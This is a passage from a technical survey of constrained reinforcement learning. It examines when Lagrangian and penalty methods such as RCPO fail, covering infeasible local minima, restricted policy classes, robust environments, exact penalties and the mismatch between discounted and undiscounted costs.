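Descent on the cost from any θ below about 0.32 ends at θ = 0, where the average cost is 1.05 per step, compared with 0.10 at θ = 1. With a limit of 0.5, θ = 0 would be an infeasible local minimum. Training starts in both states in this example, so better state coverage would not remove this minimum.

Bhandari and Russo trace the failure to a lack of closure under policy improvement. A policy class is closed if improving any policy in it always gives another policy in the class. The improved policy takes the best action in each state, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards. Near θ = 0, the improved policy stays left on the left and stays right on the right, which a single θ cannot express. In the two-step problem, the improved version of "always a" would choose b again if the first action had been b, but the agent cannot see its first action.

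A policy class can be closed without containing every policy. Bhandari and Russo prove that closure, an adequate starting distribution and a well-behaved one-step problem together make every stationary point optimal. Linear policies meet these conditions in a standard class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, as do policies that accept any offer above a threshold in a standard model of when to stop searching. Assumption 2, however, requires the class to be closed with respect to the cost, and a class designed around the reward may not be.

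### States that training never reaches

Now let the agent in the two-step problem see its first action. It has three probabilities to set: p₀ for choosing a at the start, q_a for choosing a after a, and q_b for choosing a after b. The expected cost is

J_C = p₀(1 − 0.6q_a) + (1 − p₀)q_b

This table has a parameter for every state, yet "always a" is still a local minimum. When p₀ = 1, the agent never reaches the state after b, so q_b has no effect on the cost and its gradient is zero. When q_b = 1, choosing b first leads to a mixed pair and a cost of 1, so lowering p₀ doesn't reduce the cost either.

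The minimum is no longer strict, because the agent can lower q_b without changing its cost. Once q_b is below 0.4, choosing b first has the lower cost, but the gradient does not push q_b down.

Suppose some training runs begin in the state after b. In those runs, choosing a has a cost of 1 and choosing b has none, so q_b falls to zero. The agent can then reduce its cost by lowering p₀, and "always a" is no longer a stationary point. When λ is above 2.5, the penalty outweighs the reward for two a's, and choosing b at the start is better for the agent. The best feasible policy chooses a first with probability 0.25 and then repeats its first action. Its reward is 0.25, about 90 times the highest reward the agent can achieve within the limit when it cannot see its first action.

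In their Mars rover experiment, Tessler and colleagues used random restarts, which provide this kind of coverage. Each run began in a random non-terminal state with probability 1 divided by the iteration number, and otherwise in the top left corner of the grid, where the agent also started in tests. They introduced the restarts to help exploration and did not link them to Assumption 2. They mention no such restarts for the six simulated robots.

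The decay gradually removes the artificial starts because a constrained policy should suit the real starting state. It also concentrates coverage early in training. If every run counts as one iteration, a million runs include only about 14 random starts on average, with about ten of them in the first 12,000 runs. By the time a slow multiplier has grown large enough to matter, the agent may rarely see the states it needs to learn about. Restarts also require a simulator that can place the agent in any state, so they aren't possible on a physical robot.

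A softmax policy never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, so it keeps some coverage without restarts, but this coverage can be negligible. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain of H + 2 states in which the agent earns a reward only at the far end and only one of four actions moves it along the chain. For H = 600, every policy that chooses this action with a probability between zero and 1/4 in each state has a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although its value is at least 75 below the best. If the agent instead incurs a cost of 1 everywhere except at the far end, the gradients have the same size. The policy's cost is then far too high, but at ordinary numerical precision the policy is indistinguishable from a stationary point.

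For long chains, many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that escape saddle points by looking for downward curvature would find almost none here. This is consistent with gradient domination, because the start is concentrated in one state and D can be infinite. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the chain is hard only for methods that follow the policy gradient. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve it in polynomial time. In 2019 they left open whether gradient ascent with a softmax policy always converges to the best policy when some states have zero starting probability.

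### The worst of several environments

A robust constrained MDP replaces the single environment with a set of possible ones and measures each cost in whichever environment makes it highest. A self-driving car, for example, might have to keep a safe distance on both dry and icy roads. This setting can create local minima even if the policy is a complete table and training starts in every state.

In an ordinary CMDP, the reward and the cost come from the same environment, so an algorithm can merge them into r − λc. In the robust version, the worst environment for the objective may not be the worst one for the constraint, and then the two can't be merged into a reward in a single environment. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two environments and two actions. At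 the policy that always picks the second action, switching to the first improves the objective in one environment and worsens the constraint in the other. The two gradients cancel, so the policy doesn't change, even though always picking the first action would give a better total.

Their Theorem 1 shows that such traps exist for every discount factor. The penalised objective has a strict local minimum that is worse than the best value by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 1.7 on a scale of 10 when γ = 0.9. For a suitable limit, this happens at the optimal λ, so tuning λ better does not help. The theorem does not show that the policy at this minimum breaks the limit, so by itself it is not a counterexample to Assumption 2.

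The same paper proposed an algorithm that avoids the conflict. It fixes a target for the objective, then measures how far the policy misses the target and how far it exceeds the limit. Each update reduces whichever is larger, so the algorithm never adds the two gradients. An outer search then tightens the target. Kitamura and colleagues presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for robust constrained problems.

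An erratum since added to the paper withdraws this guarantee. It lists Theorem 4 and Corollary 1, the paper's main positive result, as incorrect, but does not withdraw Theorem 1. The proof assumed that the smallest predicted improvement over a set of gradients equals the smallest over all averages of those gradients. This is false in one dimension if the two gradients are −1 and 1 and the policy can move by up to 1 in either direction. Each gradient alone gives a predicted improvement of 1, but their average is zero and gives none. A policy can therefore be stationary for the worst case even though it could improve in either environment separately.

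The erratum cites a more damaging result from *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which gives an example where the robust cost itself has a local minimum. The example has three states, two actions and two possible environments, and training starts in every state. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Another has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost. With a limit of 0.3, the second policy would be an infeasible local minimum in a problem that has a feasible solution, which Assumption 2 excludes. Gradient steps that start there never move more than three step sizes away. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had already proved, with a different construction, that robust problems can have strict local minima that are not optimal.

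The 2026 paper also shows that a better algorithm cannot be expected to fix this in general, because finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set of environments is finite and an algorithm can compute every cost and gradient efficiently. For γ = 0.9, this holds for any error tolerance below about 3.6 on a scale of 10. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

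Kitamura and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that, given full coverage, gradient domination still holds when the uncertainty has more structure. It is enough that each policy has a unique worst-case set of transition probabilities, or that one of the worst cases is at least as bad as all the others for every action in every state. The second condition holds for a single cost under sa-rectangular uncertainty, where an adversary can choose the worst transitions separately for each state and action. With one robust limit of this kind, Assumption 2 again requires only a feasible policy.

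Even with sa-rectangular uncertainty, deciding whether any policy satisfies several robust limits at once is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from combining uncertain transitions with competing costs. Several limits in one known environment do not cause it, because the first condition covers the case in which only the costs vary.

### Neural network policies

A neural network shares its parameters between states, so changing its behavior in one state usually changes its behavior in others. The agent with a single p is an extreme case. A large network can come much closer to a complete table, and the question is how close it has to be.

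Bhandari and Russo assume that, for every policy in the class, the best improvement step within the class falls short of the ideal step by at most ε. Under this and their other conditions, they show that every stationary point has an average cost per step within κε/(1 − γ) of the lowest possible, where κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the states that matter. If the limit is at least that far above the lowest possible cost, every stationary point is feasible and Assumption 2 holds. They expect flexible classes such as deep networks to have a small ε, but do not prove this for any particular network.

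The bound magnifies small errors because it multiplies ε by κ/(1 − γ). With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the paper's simplest estimate puts this factor at up to 10,000. Even an ε of 0.00001 would then allow an excess cost of 0.1 per step.

The left-right example suggests that this is a real effect, not an artefact of the proof. At θ = 0, the class misses the ideal improvement step by only 0.055. With κ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the same reasoning bounds the excess cost per step there at 1.1, and the true excess is 0.95. A small mismatch between the class and the problem can therefore produce an excess nearly as large as the theory allows. The mismatch is small because the agent spends only 5% of its time in the right-hand state, where the missed improvement lies.

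Other results also put conditions on the network or the critic. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes its global optimality guarantee as the first for policy gradients with neural networks. According to Bhandari and Russo, the analysis covers two-layer networks with so many parameters that they behave almost like simpler kernel models. RCPO's robot policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the guarantee does not obviously apply to them.

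Agarwal and colleagues study log-linear policies trained with a version of the natural gradient. Their bound on the shortfall includes a term for the error of a linear fit to the action values in the states that a good policy visits. With four actions and γ = 0.99, action values can reach 100, and the typical error of the fit must be below about 0.0025 to keep that term below 1. The guarantee applies to the best policy seen during training, which may not be the last one.

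These theorems make it plausible that larger networks have fewer bad local minima, at least with good coverage, but they do not establish Assumption 2 for an ordinary network trained on an arbitrary cost. No network can make up for information that the agent never receives. If the agent gets the same input at both steps and has no memory, a network of any size outputs the same p at both steps.

### No feasible policy, or one that training does not reach

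A growing λ can mean either that the policy class contains no feasible policy or that training has missed one, as in the two-step problem. These cases need different remedies.

We can get a class with no feasible policy by changing the costs in that problem so that b followed by a has cost 0 and every other pair has cost 1. An agent that knows which step it is on can reach zero cost, but one that doesn't has an expected cost of 1 − p(1 − p), which is at least 0.75. Since no policy in the second agent's class can meet a limit of 0.1, changing the starting point or training schedule won't help, and the agent needs either more information or a looser limit.

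A policy class can also miss the feasible set by a tiny margin. RCPO keeps its parameters inside a fixed box, so a softmax policy can never fully rule out an action. If there are two actions and each parameter must stay between −5 and 5, each action has a probability of at least 0.000045. If one action always incurs a cost and the limit is zero, every policy in the box is infeasible. Training then ends just above the limit while λ slowly rises.

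One practical test is to remove the reward and train on the cost alone from several starting points. If any run ends below the limit, a feasible policy exists. In the original two-step problem, training from a random p between 0 and 1 reaches the feasible minimum with probability 0.625, so five independent starts would all miss it less than 1% of the time. For a network, the starting points should differ in more than their random seeds, because standard initialisations tend to produce similar, nearly random behaviour.

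If every run fails, the test is inconclusive. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, dynamic programming can compute the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. If this cost is above α, no policy can satisfy the constraint. If it is below α, the chosen class may still contain no feasible policy, or training may have missed one.

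## Theory: what the size and shape of a penalty can guarantee

If training ends with the limit broken, one can raise the penalty weight or change the penalty so that it applies only above the limit. Theorems support both changes, but most of them describe the global optimum of the penalised objective, whereas training only finds a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

### Three penalties on the two-armed problem

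In the two-armed problem, reward and cost both equal p, and the best feasible policy is at the limit, p = 0.3. The excess e is J_C − α when the policy exceeds the limit and zero otherwise.

| Penalty | Objective | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight λ | p − λp | 1 if λ < 1, 0 if λ > 1, any p if λ = 1 |
| Quadratic in the excess, weight ρ | p − (ρ/2)e² | 0.3 + 1/ρ, or 1 if ρ is below about 1.4 |
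| Absolute value of the excess, weight w | p − we | 1 if w < 1, 0.3 if w > 1 |

The quadratic penalty gives p = 0.4 at ρ = 10 and p = 0.31 at ρ = 100. No finite ρ brings p down to 0.3, because the penalty's slope, ρe, shrinks to zero at the limit while the reward's slope is still 1. The absolute-value penalty's slope instead jumps from 0 to w at the limit. With any w above 1, this penalty grows faster than the reward just above the limit, and it has no effect below the limit.

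The quadratic and absolute-value penalties depend on the expected cost J_C, so a reward fixed in advance can't include them. The algorithm has to measure J_C and then train on r − λc. The quadratic penalty sets λ = ρe, and the absolute-value penalty sets λ = w while the policy breaks the limit and λ = 0 otherwise. Both penalties therefore set λ from the current violation, whereas the dual update adds up past violations.

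Large weights make both penalties harder to optimise. At ρ = 100, gradient ascent on the quadratic version diverges at step sizes above 0.02. *The Penalty Function Method*, a set of lecture notes, describes the usual remedy, which is to raise the weight in stages and start each stage from the previous solution. With the absolute-value penalty at w = 10 and a step size of 0.01, p drops by 0.09 whenever it is above the limit and climbs by 0.01 whenever it is below, so it keeps moving between about 0.21 and 0.31.

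### The exact-penalty theorem

*Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) defines a penalty as exact if some weight gives the penalised problem the same optimal value and the same optimal solutions as the constrained one. The absolute-value penalty is exact under one condition. Let J* be the best feasible reward, and suppose that at the optimal multiplier λ* no policy scores more than J* on the Lagrangian. Then for any infeasible policy and any w above λ*,

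J_R − we < J_R − λ*e ≤ J*

so an infeasible policy cannot be the best one. With several limits, w must exceed the largest of their multipliers. In the two-armed problem λ* is 1, which is the threshold in the table.

The condition holds for a CMDP if the agent may use any policy, but it can fail for a restricted class. In the previous section's two-step problem, where an agent that cannot tell its steps apart gets stuck at "always a", the best feasible policy has p ≈ 0.052. The reward there rises 0.057 times as fast as the cost, so a calculation at that point gives a multiplier of 0.057. The weight that the agent actually needs depends on what has to be feasible:

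| What has to be feasible | Weight w that ensures it |
|---|---|
| The end point of small, exact gradient steps from a feasible start | any above 0.057 |
| The global maximiser of the penalised objective | any above 3.32 |
| The end point of small gradient steps from "always a" | none |

The penalized reward of "always a" is 1 − 0.3w, which exceeds the best feasible reward of about 0.003 until w reaches 3.32. If a search starts at "always a", a larger w only makes that policy harder to leave, just as a larger λ does.

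*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, EPO, uses the absolute-value penalty for small violations, the quadratic penalty for large ones, and an equal mix of the two in between. The quadratic penalty is steeper once the normalised excess passes one half, so it pushes a badly infeasible policy back towards feasibility faster.

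The EPO paper proves that raising the penalty weight never increases the constraint violation, and that the policies converge to a constrained optimum as the weight goes to infinity. Both results assume that each stage finds the global maximiser, but EPO takes gradient steps on a neural network. According to a corollary, the absolute-value penalty needs only a finite weight, as long as it exceeds the multiplier at the constrained optimum. As written, the corollary fails for the two-step agent, where the multiplier is 0.057 but the global maximiser at w = 1 is still "always a".

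EPO's code also replaces the kink with a smooth curve, log(1 + eˣ), where x is the signed distance from the limit. This makes gradients easier to compute, but the penalty is no longer exact. Applied directly to the two-armed problem, the smooth penalty gives p = 0.405 at a weight of 1.9, 0.3 at 2 and 0.205 at 2.1, so the user again has to search for the one weight that puts p exactly at the limit.

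### Why a larger weight does not free a stuck policy

Raising λ does not move a policy out of an infeasible local minimum. Neither does raising the weight on any other penalty that increases with the expected cost, including quadratic and absolute-value penalties.

Penalizing the distance from a point to the feasible set can work instead. *Exact Penalty Principle* (Ye, 2011) studies penalties of this kind. In the two-step problem, this distance is p − 0.052 for an infeasible policy, and the slope of the reward is at most 2. A distance penalty with any weight above 2 would therefore move the agent all the way from "always a" to the best feasible policy. However, computing the distance requires knowing where the feasible policies are, which is what training is supposed to discover.

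Ye also points out that most of the literature proves the less useful direction, that a solution of the constrained problem solves the penalised one. Someone who has trained on a penalised objective needs the reverse, that a solution of the penalised problem solves the constrained one. For global optima, the distance penalty guarantees both directions once its weight is large enough, but for local optima the reverse can fail without extra conditions.

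A feasible starting point can also limit how far a policy exceeds the constraint. The method in *On the Complexity of an Augmented Lagrangian Method for Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) starts from a feasible point and accepts a new point only if its penalised objective is at least as good as the starting point's. With a plain quadratic penalty, this rule keeps the excess to at most √(2G/ρ), where G is the most reward that any policy can gain over the starting policy. If G = 1 and ρ = 200, the excess is at most 0.1. For a robot with a torque limit, the zero-torque policy is a feasible start, but RCPO does not benefit from it because its λ begins at zero.

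Byrd, Curtis and Nocedal (2008), in *Infeasibility Detection and SQP Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, instead try to detect infeasible problems quickly. Their method adjusts the penalty weight automatically and, under stated conditions, converges fast to an infeasible stationary point when the problem is infeasible. This speed is useful because λ would otherwise keep rising for the rest of the training budget. But reaching an infeasible stationary point does not prove that no feasible policy exists elsewhere.

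### How steep the cost must be

Work on non-convex optimisation usually deals with infeasible stationary points by assuming a minimum slope. Sahin, Eftekhari and colleagues (2019), in *An Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Framework for Nonconvex Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints*, do this for a method that combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For a single cost limit, and away from the edges of the parameter range, their condition becomes

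‖∇J_C‖ ≥ ν at every infeasible policy that training visits

for some fixed ν > 0. At an edge, only the part of the gradient that permitted moves can follow counts.

RCPO's Assumption 2 excludes infeasible local minima, whereas this condition excludes every infeasible point where the cost is nearly flat. The two-armed problem satisfies the condition with ν = 1. The cubic example from the section on RCPO's proof satisfies Assumption 2 but not this condition, because the slope of its cost shrinks towards zero as λ grows. The two-step agent violates the condition at "always a", where lowering the cost would require moving p outside its range.

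In return for the stronger assumption, ν gives a usable number. Let M be the largest slope of the reward. At an interior stationary point the two pulls balance, so ‖∇J_R‖ = λ‖∇J_C‖. If the policy is infeasible, the right-hand side is at least λν, and therefore λ ≤ M/ν. This has three consequences:

- With the linear penalty, λ cannot remain above M/ν while the policy rests at an infeasible point, so a cap λ_max above M/ν is high enough.
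- With the absolute-value penalty, any w above M/ν leaves no infeasible stationary points.
- With the quadratic penalty, the excess at a stationary point is at most M/(νρ).

If M = 1, keeping the excess below 0.01 requires ρ = 100 when ν = 1 and ρ = 10,000 when ν = 0.01.

The gradient domination inequality implies that a full policy table with coverage meets the condition if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. But the slope it guarantees can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, a coverage ratio D of 100 and a limit that is 1 above the lowest possible cost, the inequality guarantees a predicted improvement G of only 0.0001.

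In *Rate-improved Inexact Augmented Lagrangian Method for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) adopt the same condition. They argue that an assumption of this kind is necessary because no polynomial-time method can find nearly feasible points of arbitrary nonlinear systems. Their algorithm does not need to know ν. They prove that the condition holds for linear equality constraints combined with certain simple bounds, but the expected cost of a neural network policy is not linear in the policy's parameters.

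Sahin and colleagues estimated that their algorithm needs about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε. Li and colleagues trace this figure to a misquoted result and correct it to 1/ε⁴, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many evaluations instead of 1,000. They achieve 1/ε³ with a different inner solver.

Neither paper tests the condition on reinforcement learning, but a training run could monitor it by recording the size of the cost gradient whenever the policy breaks the limit. Sampling noise biases this measurement upwards, so the estimated gradient is rarely near zero even where the true gradient is. The dot product of two gradients estimated from independent batches avoids this bias, because its average is the squared length of the true gradient. If the dot product falls towards zero while the policy still breaks the limit, the policy is probably approaching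 a trap. A value well above zero is evidence only about the policies that training has visited so far.

### Penalising only the runs that exceed the limit

The linear penalty applies to every unit of cost, even in runs that stay well within the limit. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts λ times a run's total cost from its reward only if that total exceeds the limit. To make this possible, it includes the cost accumulated so far in the state.

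Their Theorem 3.5 gives a finite λ above which every optimal policy for this penalised problem also satisfies the limit on expected cost:

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe)/g

R_free is the best reward with no limit, and R_safe is the best reward if no run may exceed the limit. The margin g is the limit minus the most that runs within the limit can contribute to the expected cost.

The proof bounds the optimal policy's penalty. A policy that never exceeds the limit incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy scores at least R_safe. Its reward is at most R_free, so its penalty is at most R_free − R_safe. Runs over the limit therefore add at most (R_free − R_safe)/λ to its expected cost, and the threshold on λ keeps this amount within the margin. If some policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit in every run, g is zero and the theorem gives no finite threshold.

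Jiang and colleagues compare their penalty with a Lagrangian one using an example with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes each have reward 8 and cost 5, and the third has reward 3 and cost 3. The Lagrangian penalty makes the third route the best choice when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. Under their penalty, the third route keeps its full reward of 3, so any λ above 1 is enough. The theorem requires λ ≥ 5, which is higher than this example needs.

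The lower weight does not produce a better policy in this example. Every route must have a probability of at least 0.1, and both methods then take the third route 80% of the time. That policy earns 4 at an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8). The best feasible policy takes the third route half the time and earns 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4. An absolute-value penalty on the expected excess would find this best policy with any weight above 2.5.

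Theorem 3.5 therefore guarantees feasibility but not the best feasible reward, and it too assumes that training solves the penalised problem. A variant that penalises each run only for its excess gives an optimal policy under a different constraint, a limit on the average excess per run. But λ determines that limit, so the user cannot choose it directly.

### Avoiding failure states altogether

When the limit is zero, the excess equals the cost, because the cost cannot be negative. The ordinary linear penalty is then already an absolute-value penalty, so a large enough fixed weight can be exact.

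*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for agents that must never enter a set of failure states. A state is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a shelf has not yet broken, but its state is no longer viable. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a maximum time T between leaving the viable states and failing. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and earns the most reward that a safe policy can.

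The required penalty can be large because discounting reduces its effect on the earlier decision that caused the failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 12.7 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 15,300 if it can take 500 steps. They recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain.

The penalty size needed also depends on the reward. In a simulated satellite task with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty worked when the agent earned reward only at the target equilibrium. When it also earned reward for passing near the target altitude at any speed, including speeds that made failure inevitable, the penalty had to be at least 111.

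Massiani and colleagues also show that the result does not extend to a non-zero limit on risk. In their counterexample, as in the two-armed problem, there is one penalty at which every policy ties. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to such limits. This conclusion holds for a fixed penalty on failure, but not for an absolute-value penalty on the expected excess.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) addresses limits that apply at every step. It adds a quadratic term and sets the cost of safe steps to zero. Its proof that the reward approaches the constrained optimum requires the quadratic weight to go to infinity and an exact maximiser to be found at each weight.

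Many algorithms also add a bonus for random behaviour, called entropy regularisation, and a finite penalty is then no longer exact, even when the limit is zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that the optimal policy then gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. But a large enough penalty can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, it is safe to always take the action the optimal policy makes most likely.

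The penalty has to grow with the size of the bonus. In the two-armed problem with a limit of zero and a penalty of 2, the agent picks arm A with probability 0.000045 if the bonus has a weight of 0.1, and 0.27 if the weight is 1. Even at a weight of 0.1, an agent that faced the same choice 1,000 times in a run would pick arm A at least once in about 4% of runs.

These results concern globally optimal policies represented as tables with a separate entry for each state. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes the best neural network policy safe, because a network uses the same parameters for safe and unsafe states.

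## Theory: penalising one cost while limiting another

In most of the examples so far, the policy trains on the same cost that the limit applies to. Much real code uses two costs, as RCPO does with its guiding cost J_Cγ and its original cost J_C. A policy can then minimise the guiding cost and still break the limit. Assumption 4 in RCPO's proof rules this out, but the assumption can fail even in a problem with a single choice between two options.

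### Which cost trains the policy

Most critics predict a discounted sum, but people who set limits usually care about other quantities, such as the number of collisions in an episode, the average torque, the chance of a crash or the safety of each state.

The code in OmniSafe's documentation penalises one cost and limits another. In its version of PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, the policy loss contains λ times the cost advantage, which the library estimates with a discount factor. The function that updates λ instead uses the logged cost of whole episodes. The formulas on the same page write J^C for both, so only the code shows the difference.

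Other implementations also penalise one cost while limiting another. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train value functions on discounted targets but evaluate policies on undiscounted totals, with a budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) updates λ from the realised episode cost, while its policy minimises λ times the critic's prediction. The paper gives that prediction a theoretical range of 0 to 100, which fits a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, whereas an undiscounted total could reach 1,000.

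The episode total says little about the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a total of 25 can give very different values:

| How the total of 25 is spread | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| 1 per step for the first 25 steps | 22.2 |
| 0.025 at every step | 2.5 |
| 1 per step for the last 25 steps | 0.0012 |

### A violation that discounting hides

Suppose an agent makes one choice at the start of an episode. Option "now" incurs a cost of 1 at step 0. Option "later" incurs a cost of 1 at step 20 and another 1 at step 21. The limit on the expected undiscounted total cost is 1.5. If p is the probability of choosing "later", the expected total is 1 + p, so a policy is feasible when p is at most 0.5.

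| γ | Discounted cost of "now" | Discounted cost of "later" | Option with the lower guiding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.231 | "later", with a total of 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.63 | "now", with a total of 1 |

The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.967, where γ²⁰(1 + γ) = 1. Below that value, the only local minimum of the guiding cost is "always later", which breaks the limit, so Assumption 4 fails. Assumption 2 still holds, because the only local minimum of the original cost is "always now".

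Discounting affects expected cost in the same way as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step. The real episode always reaches step 20, but at γ = 0.9 an episode that could end this way would have an 88% chance of ending before then, so "later" would usually incur no cost.

Now suppose that "later" also earns 1 more in discounted reward. At γ = 0.9, its lead over "now" in penalised reward is

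1 + 0.769λ

Training therefore chooses "later". Each dual update then adds 0.5η to λ, which makes "later" look even better. At γ = 0.99, "later" leads by 1 − 0.628λ, so "now" becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1.59.

If "now" earns 1 more instead, the outcome at γ = 0.9 depends on the initial λ. If λ starts at zero, the policy chooses "now" and λ stays at zero. If λ starts above 1.30, the policy chooses "later" and λ then rises without limit. A user who sets a high initial λ as a precaution would cause the violation.

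The policy in this example is a complete table, with no function approximation, and the gradients can be exact. The gradient domination result from the section on local minima applies, but it only guarantees that training finds the policy with the lowest guiding cost, which here is the wrong one.

A discount factor of 0.99 can also hide violations if the delay is longer. Two units of cost count for less than one immediate unit if they are incurred 69 steps later, as do ten units incurred about 230 steps later. Both delays fit within an episode of 1,000 steps.

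Limits on averages and on crashes can produce the same reversal. Suppose a robot can choose between two gaits, and its average torque must not exceed 0.25. The first gait uses a torque of 0.3 and ends the run with a fall after 100 steps. The second uses 0.2 and lasts 1,000 steps. The first gait breaks the limit, but its guiding cost at γ = 0.99 is lower (19.0 against 20.0). In practice, a robot can often lower its torque further, so the reversal need not create a trap.

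For a crash that ends the run, the guiding cost is γ raised to the number of the step at which the crash happens. A 4% chance of crashing at step 100 therefore has a lower guiding cost than a 2% chance at step 10. In the Mars rover grid that Tessler and colleagues used, the shorter path is riskier, so the safer path probably also delays any crash. At crash limits of both 0.01 and 0.5, RCPO converged faster and with less variance than training on the Lagrangian from complete runs. This is good evidence that RCPO works when the guiding cost ranks policies correctly, but the experiment does not test what happens when the ranking is wrong.

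### When Assumption 4 holds

If costs are never negative and no run lasts more than T steps, each unit of cost keeps at least γ^(T−1) of its weight after discounting. It follows that

γ^(T−1) × expected total ≤ J_Cγ ≤ expected total

Any policy with J_Cγ ≤ γ^(T−1)α therefore satisfies a limit of α on the total. If every local minimum of the guiding cost meets this bound, Assumption 4 holds. In the example, T is 22 and this test confirms the assumption for γ above 0.981, somewhat higher than the true switch at 0.967. For 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the test requires a guiding cost below 0.0011 at γ = 0.99, but only below 9.2 at γ = 0.999.

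Discounting does less harm in two cases. First, if every cost falls at the same step, such as the last step of a fixed-length episode, the guiding cost is a constant multiple of the total, so both have the same local minima and Assumption 4 reduces to Assumption 2. Second, if the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the policies with zero guiding cost are exactly the feasible ones. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a limit of zero to turn an expected cost into a ban on every costly state-action pair. Training could still be slow to remove late violations, because a cost at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066 at γ = 0.99.

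Another sufficient condition is that one policy minimises both costs and no other policy is a local minimum of the guiding cost. Training on the guiding cost then leads to that policy. It has the lowest possible original cost, so it satisfies the original constraint if any policy does.

A shared minimiser is not enough without these two conditions. If the earlier two-step agent, which cannot tell its steps apart, incurs the cost at the second step, the guiding cost is γJ_C. "Always b" then minimises both costs, but "always a" remains an infeasible local minimum of both. In the new example, the problem at γ ≈ 0.967 is a tie, since "now" minimises both costs but "later" has the same guiding cost. The zero-torque policy that Tessler and colleagues use to defend Assumption 4 is also a shared minimiser.

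For tasks that never end, Blackwell showed that a policy that is optimal for a discount factor γ very close to 1 is also optimal for the long-run average. Zhang and Ross (2021) explain this result in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*. Applied to costs, it means that a policy table with full coverage satisfies Assumption 4 for an average-cost limit if γ is high enough and a feasible policy exists. How high γ must be depends on the problem, and Zhang and Ross warn that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to 1.

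The limit can also be applied to the discounted cost itself, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which updates λ from a moving average of cost estimates. Assumption 4 then reduces to Assumption 2, but the user must choose a limit in discounted units. If the limit of 1.5 applied to the discounted cost at γ = 0.9, both "now" and "later" would satisfy it and λ would fall to zero. With two different costs, λ rises, which at least warns the user.

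The earlier test of training without the reward also works here if we train on the guiding cost and then measure the original cost. If training settles at a local minimum where the original cost is above α, Assumption 4 is false for that task.

### Training on the average or the episode total

A long-run average can have a critic of its own, even though it is not a discounted sum. Zhang and Ross subtract the average cost from the cost of each step, so the critic's target for a state is

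c − (average cost) + prediction for the next state

If the average cost is 0.25, the current cost is 0.4 and the critic predicts 3 for the next state, the target is 0.4 − 0.25 + 3 = 3.15. The critic estimates how much more cost than average the agent will incur from each state onwards. This method doesn't need a discount factor.

Zhang and Ross apply this to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update and requires the predicted cost to stay below the limit. They show that CPO needs only minor changes to handle limits on averages, which Tessler and colleagues had listed it as unable to do. They also prove that the average cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most ξ√(2δ), where δ bounds the size of the update and ξ grows with the time the agent takes to get from one state to another. The corresponding bound for discounted costs, rescaled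 to an average, goes to infinity as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Zhang and Ross tested an average-cost version of CPO, abbreviated ACPO, on simulated robots with a speed limit. *ACPO* (2023) came later but describes its own average-cost method as the first practical one based on policy optimisation. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the main argument for average-cost methods, that discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

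*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) also bounds the violations that accumulate during learning. Its algorithm plans each policy to stay below the limit by a margin, which compensates for random variation in the observed costs and errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

A long-run average ignores the beginning of a run, which is the opposite weakness to that of a discounted sum. If a robot collides at each of its first 1,000 steps and never again, its long-run average is 0 collisions per step, but its average over a 1,000-step episode is 1. A critic for the long-run average is therefore unreliable for short episodes whose early steps are unusual.

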